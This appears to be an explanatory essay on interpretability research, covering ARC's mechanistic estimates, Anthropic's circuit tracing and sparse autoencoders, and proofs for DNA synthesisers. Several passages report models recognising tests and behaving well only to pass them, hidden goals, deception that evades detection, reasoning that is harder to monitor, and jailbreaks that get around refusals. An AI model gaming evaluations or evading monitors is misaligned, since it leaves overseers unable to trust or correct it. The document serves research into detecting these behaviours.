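ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a network takes inputs of n bits, and an analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A statistician would conclude that the average is close to 1. The mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, which includes those 100 outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for all other inputs. It would change further only if someone found a reason in the weights for the network to output 1. This rule makes sense for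 a system that might recognise tests and behave well only during them, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

### Two tests for an estimate

ARC's first test compares the squared error of an estimate with that of sampling with the same amount of computing. If the output of a single run has variance σ², the average of N runs has an expected squared error of σ²/N. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 runs give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points, and halving that error takes 40,000 runs. One estimate might be close by luck, so researchers average the squared error over many networks.

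ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. It says that for every network design there is an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the weights there is an explanation π, not much longer than θ itself, that G can use. Given a tolerance ε, G may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network. In an early version of the conjecture, π could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore requires G to answer randomly chosen questions c about the network M, with an error that satisfies

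E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].

Here E_x and Var_x are the average and the variance over random inputs x, and E_c is the average over questions. The right-hand side is the squared error that 1/ε² samples would give.

The explanation π is meant for an algorithm to use, and people may never understand it. ARC expects that it could be as large and incomprehensible as the network. In this approach, safety still depends on understanding the network's computations, but a person doesn't have to be the one who understands them.

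The second test, surprise accounting, measures how much an explanation leaves to chance. A coincidence with probability p counts as log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads counts as 1 bit. The total is

surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. It outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. The first observation is that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. This observation takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3) bits, for a total of about 107. The second is that the circuit has two halves and one is the negation of the other, so the final gate computes "A or not A", which is always true. Checking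 this takes another 15 bits for the pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the pattern of AND and OR gates. The total falls to 23 bits because no surprise remains.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing the network. If training picked a one-in-2⁴⁰ network, an explanation with 40 bits of surprise is as good as anyone should expect. By this standard, a look-up table is an adequate explanation of unrelated facts that a network has memorised, provided no other explanation has a lower total surprise. The bit counts depend on how one defines a random circuit or network. ARC has acknowledged that this choice is somewhat arbitrary and that it hasn't solved the problem.

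### Ten weights, 32 weights and 432 weights

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as test cases for attempts to understand networks completely. The ones ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. They are recurrent, like the networks that Michaud and colleagues turned into Python programs, and their hidden neurons use the ReLU activation function.

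The smallest has two hidden neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has to report the position of the smaller one. ARC's researchers worked out how to set the weights by hand so that the neurons end up holding

ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

For the inputs 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0. The first value is larger, so the network outputs that the smaller number came first. This version of the network is always correct.

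The trained network does almost the same thing. Imagine every pair of inputs as a point on a plane. Each neuron is either on or off, which divides the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the score for the second position minus the score for the first is

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the wedge. The network should switch its answer exactly where x₀ = x₁. Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of that line, and comparing a₀ with a₁ is enough to show that the network is right throughout them. The line runs through the other two. There the network would be perfect if a₀ and a₁ were equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

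The error rate follows from this small difference. The network switches its answer along x₁ = (a₀/a₁)x₀, a line whose slope differs from 1 by 1/2,048. Near a slope of 1, changing the slope by δ turns a line by δ/2 radians, so the angle between the two lines is 1/4,096 of a radian. The network is wrong only between them, in one sliver in each of the two wedges, and together the slivers take up 1/2,048 of a radian. The inputs are independent normal random numbers, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely. The error rate is therefore

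(1/2,048) / 2π = 1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 in 13,000,

very close to the measured rate. ARC obtained this figure with a handful of calculations, where sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

The surprise comes from the facts about the weights that someone has to check along the way:

| Fact checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The sign of each of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
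| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four one-sided wedges | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the other two | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The calculation is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains after these checks. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation done in training, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. ARC therefore regards the network as fully understood.

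The method checks every wedge, and the number of wedges grows exponentially with the number of steps the network takes. For much longer lists, the checks would take more bits than the weights contain. ARC next analysed a network with four hidden neurons and 32 weights, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries among the weights. Their estimates of the network's accuracy were roughly as efficient as sampling, and they think they "more-or-less" understand the network, though they are less sure than with the first. They also built a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

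The third network has 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Checking every region is no longer practical, so the researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable meaning. Two of them, numbers 2 and 4, hardly depend on the others. When the network reads a new number x, their values p and q become approximately

p′ = p + q and q′ = ReLU(x − p − q).

Reading the list 3, 7, 5, 9 gives:

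| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it, so their sum is always the largest number so far. Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on these two. Neurons 1 and 6, for instance, each track the maximum of the list with one recent number left out. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. The researchers used this idea to design a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time.

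The researchers didn't analyse the trained network any further. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in their design. They also haven't accounted for the errors in their approximations, which are larger for the more complicated neurons. They can describe part of what the network does but can't deduce its 95.3% accuracy from its weights.

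ARC has challenged other researchers to find a method that does this as efficiently as sampling, and says that success would be a major breakthrough for most of its larger networks. One reader who responded online found that four neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the hidden state moves along a spiral, with the angle recording the position. ARC asked whether the second reader could turn that account into an estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader then worked out how the network behaves given which neurons are on at each step, but didn't estimate its accuracy.

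### From layer to layer in a random network

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) studies networks made only of MLP layers, with n neurons in each layer and every weight drawn at random. It presents an algorithm that uses the weights of one such network to estimate the network's average output when the inputs are independent normal random numbers.

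It does this by tracking cumulants, which summarise the neurons' activity statistically, through the network. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances, where the covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. Cumulants of third order and above are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activity departs from one.

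Each layer forms weighted sums and then applies ReLU. Weighted sums are easy to handle. If a neuron receives 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum has mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. ReLU then sets the negative values to 0. The mean rises to 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and the variance falls to 0.34. The third-order cumulant rises from 0 to 0.33 because the distribution has become lopsided.

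ReLU also changes how neurons vary together. If two neurons receive normal inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c, the covariance after ReLU is

c/4 + c²/(4π) + smaller terms in c⁴, c⁶ and so on.

In a wide random network, the covariance c between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n. For n = 256 that is about 1/16, and the terms beyond c² come to roughly a ten-millionth, so the algorithm can drop them. But when a neuron is compared with itself, c is 1, and the first two terms give 0.33 instead of the correct 0.34. This error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so Wu and colleagues calculate such cases separately. When they left out this correction and a related one, the algorithm stopped improving with width.

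A user chooses the highest order K of cumulants to track. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, about 65,000 entries in its covariance table and nearly 17 million third-order entries, so the computation needed rises steeply with K. But the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the number of neurons in a layer, because the sum of many random contributions is close to normal and its higher-order cumulants are therefore small.

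Wu and colleagues proved that this is faster than sampling. Each run of the network takes about n² operations per layer, and a squared error of ε² requires about 1/ε² runs, so sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The best version of their algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n less. The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently large n, when ε² is no larger than about 1/n². It also assumes that the neurons apply a polynomial instead of ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof.

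This theorem bounds the method's average squared error over random choices of the weights, so the estimate for any one network may still be far off. It doesn't cover trained weights.

The experiments did use ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling for networks with four hidden layers, and about 1,000 times for those with two. With eight hidden layers, they were less efficient than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues tested five random networks and got the correct averages from some 17 billion samples of each. They compared methods by counting arithmetic operations. In their current software, minor steps that hardly affect this count take most of the running time.

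The method's main weakness is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the network's width, so a deeper network would also have to be wider to keep the error from growing. In 2026 ARC started a public contest to improve on the algorithm, saying that its methods break down as depth grows. The first full phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers then changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, which reduced L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, partly to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

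### Failures too rare to sample

ARC wants these estimates mainly for catastrophic outputs that are too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in a billion uses. A service that handles a billion requests a day would fail about once a day, but a developer would need about 3 billion test runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Estimating the rate to within about 10% would require around 100 failures, or 100 billion runs.

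Knowing why failures happen could make it much easier to estimate how likely they are. ARC imagines a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while about 3 million are enough to get a rough figure for each condition separately. But if the network had learned to bring about the second and third conditions whenever it noticed the first, the conditions would not be independent, and the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

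Wu and colleagues tested their algorithm on rare events in their random networks by estimating how often an output neuron's input exceeds a high threshold. With the compute needed for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. Their algorithm's typical error was below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that. It continued to beat the alternatives they tried until the probabilities fell to around 1 in 50 million.

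In ARC's plan, developers would then train the model to minimize the estimated probability of catastrophe. Ordinary training can't reliably do this, because the model may never encounter a dangerous situation during training. As a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are only reliable for random weights and the smaller network's weights stopped being random as it learned.

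The plan also needs a program that decides which outputs count as catastrophic, so it still faces the specification problem. ARC suggests building this detector from several trusted AI models that investigate each output at length. A cleverer model might still fool them, and then even a perfect estimate would show how often the detector flags an output rather than how often an output is catastrophic.

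### Obstacles to reaching trained networks

The algorithm for random networks works because the weights are random, but training arranges them to produce particular behaviour. ARC therefore doesn't expect cumulants to be enough for trained networks, because the largest ones may be of high order and the algorithm drops high-order cumulants. By the end of 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. Its general plan is to start with a method that works for random weights and correct it as training adds structure.

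In June 2026, ARC's Winer wrote that the organisation did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Winer also described an obstacle from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no practical analysis of its code reveals anything beyond what its inputs and outputs already show. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in the same way, studying them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC proposes instead to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it forms. It conjectures that finding the explanation this way need not take longer than the training, which would roughly double the cost of a model. The method would require access from the start of training, so a company that kept building on an old model might have to train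 a new one from scratch.

The most detailed criticism comes from a researcher who left ARC in January 2025 because they were sceptical of the plan. Their main objection is that any method must accept some regularities without explanation, because models learn facts from data. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the model explains those events. But a method that also accepted "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" without explanation would miss a model that behaves well only to avoid detection.

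ARC replied in 2026 that it now intends to explain everything about the computation and to accept only facts about the data without explanation. For example, it wants to deduce from a chess program's weights how much losing the queen reduces the program's chance of winning, rather than measure this by playing games. It also prefers the facts it accepts to be simple. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, but the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favours simple facts wouldn't assume it. Winer adds that sampling is safe for facts about the world because nobody has optimised the world to deceive the developers, whereas training may have optimised the model to deceive them. This clarifies the distinction between computation and data, but ARC has yet to test the approach on a trained model, and Winer says ARC has spent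 very little time on real data.

A second objection was that a search for explanations could spend its effort on the wrong things. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. If the search were rewarded for finding that connection, it might rediscover Newton's laws and run out of time before it reached anything related to deception. ARC replies that it no longer plans to choose which facts to explain. It wants one explanation, about as large as the model, that covers all the structure the model acquired in training, and it would use whatever computing time remains for unstructured details. ARC accepts that this makes the plan look much more ambitious.

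The critic also asked what happens when a model hands its work to people or to another AI. If the explanation is only that the helper is competent and wants to do the job, it can't distinguish honest work from cheating. ARC agrees, and says its methods would not guarantee that AI systems built by an aligned model are also aligned.

Forecasts of success are low even within ARC. Paul Christiano, who returned as its executive director in 2026, thinks it very likely that every computation has an explanation. But in *Returning to ARC* (2026), he thinks it more likely than not that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is much harder than training the network. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers at about 10%. The former researcher's estimate was close to zero. Christiano expects that if the approach is going to fail, there is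 a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

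## How far understanding of large language models has got

ARC's researchers couldn't fully explain a network with 432 weights. Other researchers have studied commercial language models instead, accepting much less complete explanations so they can learn about the systems people use. Anthropic has published the most detailed work of this kind.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes a word, each layer produces thousands of numbers called activations. Most of these numbers respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers to store them in.

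A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a model has only two numbers but stores three concepts, as three directions on a plane:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87).

If only B is present, with strength 2, the activations are (−1, 1.74). The first number changes whenever any of the three concepts appears, so it means little by itself. But someone who knows the three directions can tell that B is present.

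A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such directions, called features, from a large collection of recorded activations. It approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … ,

where each d is a direction and each f, which is never negative, measures how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes the sum towards x and pushes most of the f values to zero. The second pressure is necessary because many sums fit equally well. In the example, strengths of 1, 3 and 1 also give (−1, 1.74), since equal amounts of A, B and C cancel out. The autoencoder settles on B alone because that answer is sparser, although nothing in the activations rules out the other one. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

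In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported that the company had found over 30 million features in one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for music genres that express discontent. He added that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case Anthropic had found about 3% of them.

Some of the features may also be wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading sparse autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though the features they found, added together, accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Features may be easier or harder to recover in real models, and nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against.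 Anyone who tried to base a proof on features would first have to deal with the possibility that they are wrong.

### From Dallas to Austin

A sparse autoencoder describes what a model represents at one point in its computation, but not how the model got there or what it does next. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed a way to trace these steps. They trained a network called a transcoder to imitate the output of the model's MLPs, using features in place of neurons. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP output at that layer and all later ones.

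To study a particular prompt, the researchers make two adjustments. They add "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder gets wrong, and they hold the model's attention fixed at the pattern it had on that prompt. The total input to a feature t is then a simple sum,

hₜ = Σ aₛwₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activity of an earlier feature s and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection between them. Drawing the features as points and the terms of these sums as arrows produces an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes those that hardly affect the answer.

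A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital city. The Texas features and the capital-city features then both promote "Austin". Arrows also lead directly from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step reasoning.

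The graph describes a modified copy of the model, so the researchers tested it by changing the same features in the original:

| Change to the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features that favour naming a capital | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California ones | The model answers "Sacramento" |

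The researchers found the California features by tracing the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The last result is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step about the state, at least in this sentence.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in those cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

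Other measurements also show large gaps. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in a small 18-layer model with transcoder features and ran it without error nodes. It chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded words that the original had predicted with more than 80% confidence, which made it fairly demanding. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Simplifying a graph enough for people to read typically removes about 20% of the explanation that remains.

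Some of the missing parts are essential. Because the method holds attention fixed, it can't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. When asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, the model answers B. The graph shows that a feature had marked B as the correct option, but not how the model recognised that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues found that this omission made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

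Error nodes are another obstacle, because nobody can interpret them. In one test, someone asked for malware in scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the graph's nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder's training data probably included little text of this kind, but a safety guarantee would have to cover such inputs too.

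Labels can also be wrong. For addition, the researchers could check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on examples of text. For instance, they had labelled a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 as a feature for any total ending in 5. Labels for features related to refusing requests or deceiving people can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every case.

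Finally, the transcoder may reach the same result as the model in a different way. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original and in the copy. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, scoring about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences then grew from layer to layer. In the work on compact proofs, the real errors often stayed small while the proved bounds on them became enormous. Here the measured errors grow too, so a better method of proof wouldn't be enough.

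An attribution graph is a hypothesis about how a model produced one word in response to one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues write that the gaps in their understanding are "still unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that powerful models are aligned and controllable. If their methods found nothing wrong with a model, they would treat that as only very modest evidence that it was safe.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

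Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of whether the features were useful for a practical task. They wanted to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They compared features with a much older tool called a linear probe, which computes

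score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

from the activations x, using weights fitted to examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on types of jailbreak that it hadn't seen in training. No single autoencoder feature could separate the training examples properly. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new jailbreaks. A probe trained on the autoencoder's approximation of the activations, instead of the activations themselves, also did worse. So the autoencoder had apparently lost some information about whether a request was harmful, which matters for any guarantee because it means that the unexplained remainder isn't just noise.

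In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions. Simpler methods did about as well as sparse autoencoders on tasks where the autoencoders had seemed promising, such as finding flaws in datasets. The researchers included Tegmark and Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Under its pragmatic approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, try the simplest methods first and judge methods by whether they solve the problem. The team didn't rule out complete reverse-engineering, but called it one bet among several.

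Its main example came from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented being tested. When they subtracted that direction from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They exposed a fault in the tests with very little understanding of the rest of the model. The direction may also have carried concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind thinks this unlikely but worth checking.

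After working out the clock-face method that a small network had learned for modular addition, Nanda thought researchers might come to understand everything important in a language model. By September 2025 Nanda had become less hopeful, and told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there was no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want". Nanda also doubted that any other method could provide them, and compared the task to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

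This is a forecast based on experience, and Nanda offered no proof that guarantees are impossible. The comparison with a person also leaves out the full access that researchers have to a network. But they have had that access from the start and haven't yet produced a nearly complete account of any large model.

### Amodei's aim for 2027

In the April 2025 essay, Amodei was much more optimistic. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei also bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a dependable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. Neither would prove a model safe, because a method that reliably found most problems could still miss the most dangerous one.

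With 2027 a few weeks away, Anthropic doesn't appear to have reached the first goal. Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the company's interpretability team used to focus on understanding networks fully by breaking them into parts. Over the past year it has moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says it is increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations, which suggests these monitors aren't yet reliable enough.

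One reason for the urgency is that developers are losing another source of evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI systems can read it for signs of trouble. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

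Anthropic's newer tools produce results that are easier to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to describe a list of activations in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

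However, the training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward true ones, so the two copies could in principle settle on wording that works for them but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their audit's findings with other methods. The method is a sensible way to investigate a model, but a proof would need a limit on how wrong the descriptions can be.

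Another tool, the J-lens, which came out in July 2026, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers before the model produces a word. For each layer it uses one fixed table, which researchers calculate by averaging the effects of small changes in the activations over many positions in text. Some positions make this average very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the activations into clusters and learned to ignore the clusters that gave poor results. Their version was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, points out that the J-lens reveals patterns from only a subset of the model's computations.

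### Whether there is enough structure to find

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) sets out why Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the mechanistic approach rests on a mistake. Hendrycks regards AI models as complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour depends on countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following individual molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out almost everything. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. A short explanation would also tend to omit rare cases, where the risks often lie.

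Hendrycks adds that the field has a poor record. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision, but some barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a model with 70 billion weights used for one task, but those components worked less well when the researchers slightly changed the task's format. Hendrycks prefers to start from patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to control the model, without trying to explain each part.

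The argument about length is convincing if a person has to hold the whole explanation in mind. It is weaker against ARC, which expects its explanations to be as large as the network and intends them for algorithms. Similarly, Lean checked the Riemann proof without anyone having to read it.

The point about rare cases is harder to answer, and the Google DeepMind team largely agrees with it. The team thinks that some clear structure in networks drives the main features of their behaviour, but that a long tail of messy rules of thumb also affects performance. It says researchers have made little progress in understanding that long tail.

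Hendrycks wrote that the field's returns had been "roughly nonexistent", which seems too harsh. By then Anthropic had run an exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and the fastest team had used a sparse autoencoder. The exercise was easier than a real investigation, because the teams had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had practical value, although it used a single direction across many neurons, which is closer to the approach Hendrycks recommends.

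Lindsey and colleagues defend starting from a model's parts because researchers who look only for known patterns must first guess what to look for. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", their graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found planned words like these in about half the poems they examined.

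Other research suggests that networks can contain simple structure, and that developers can encourage it. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described training small language models with almost all the weights set to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. They could then trace complete circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. However, such models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of similar ability. Research from February 2026 found that transformers trained separately on the same task could have different weights but share a compact "algorithmic core" that carries out the task. This suggests that some explanations will apply to more than one network, but a core that is sufficient for one task doesn't explain the network's other abilities.

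### Finding a fault and ruling one out

To show that a model has a fault, researchers need only one convincing example. They can form a hypothesis from a partial explanation, change the relevant activations and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted, without understanding the rest of the model. A partial explanation is also enough to work out why a model misbehaved in a particular incident, improve a test that the model has learned to recognise, or add a monitor that catches some harmful requests.

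Showing that a fault is absent is much harder, because a search that finds nothing is only as informative as the search is thorough. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and their audit detects half of all hidden goals and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If an audit that detects 90% of hidden goals finds nothing, that chance falls to 1.1%. For it to fall to one in a million, the audit could miss no more than about one hidden goal in 110,000. Developers can't measure such a low miss rate by planting goals in models and looking for them, and a goal that arises by itself in training may be harder to find than a planted one.

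A proof has to show that nothing in the model can produce the forbidden behaviour on any input the proof covers. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that there must not be enough left unexplained "to contain the deception". A rule that makes a model misbehave when it reads one particular phrase might need only a handful of features out of a billion, so an explanation with an error of 20% could easily miss it.

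A proof can sometimes ignore large parts of a system. The seL4 proof can ignore other programs because they can change only the memory they have access to. Language models have no comparable barriers inside them. Lindsey and colleagues found that features in the first layer sometimes strongly affect the output directly, bypassing the features in between. Unless developers build models with such barriers, a proof would have to show that the effect of almost every part is limited.

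## Whether a proof can cover the physical world: the DNA synthesiser

Nobody can yet prove much about what happens inside a large language model. Tegmark and Omohundro also proposed a defence that doesn't require such proofs. It relies on proofs about the machines that an AI system, or a person using one, would need to do physical harm. One example is the DNA synthesiser, a laboratory machine that takes a sequence written in the letters A, C, G and T and makes the corresponding molecule. Under their proposal, these machines would not run without a proof of safety. The example is a good test because the machine's input is text, which computers can reason about exactly, but the danger is to human bodies.

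### From "harmless" to a list

Taken literally, the proof would have to establish that

for every sequence x, if the machine makes x, then x cannot harm people.

This requires an exact definition of harm and a world model that covers what the molecule could do in a body and what people might do with it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing library Hypothesis, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He pointed out that biologists don't know what all the DNA in the human body is and haven't identified a large share of the RNA.

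Omohundro later explained that he had something much simpler in mind: a digital version of the laboratory rule that a committee must approve risky work. The proof would then have to establish that

if the machine makes x, then x carries a valid digital signature from the committee.

A simpler rule still would use a list of sequences known to be dangerous:

if the machine makes x, then x matches nothing on the list.

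Comparing two pieces of text is routine for a computer, so a proof that the control program obeys this rule would resemble the proofs that AI systems already write for ordinary software.

| Property | What the proof needs | What people must judge without a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless to people | A world model of human biology and of how people use DNA | Which effects count as harm |
| Approved by a committee | A model of the machine, and the assumption that nobody can forge a signature | Whether each approved sequence is safe |
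| Matches nothing on a list | A model of the machine | Whether the list is right |

The second and third properties are easier to prove because a theorem about signatures or lists contains no facts about disease. Its value therefore depends on how well the committee or the people who compiled the list did their work. Such a proof could still be worth having, because it could show that no input to the control program can make the machine ignore the committee's decision.

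Even the list rule is partly about the physical world. The machine has to make the molecule its program orders, and it has to be the machine the proof describes. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on provably compliant hardware for this. They suggest that such hardware should delete its secret keys when it detects tampering and, in some situations, also destroy any dangerous material inside.

### Five limits on proofs about the world

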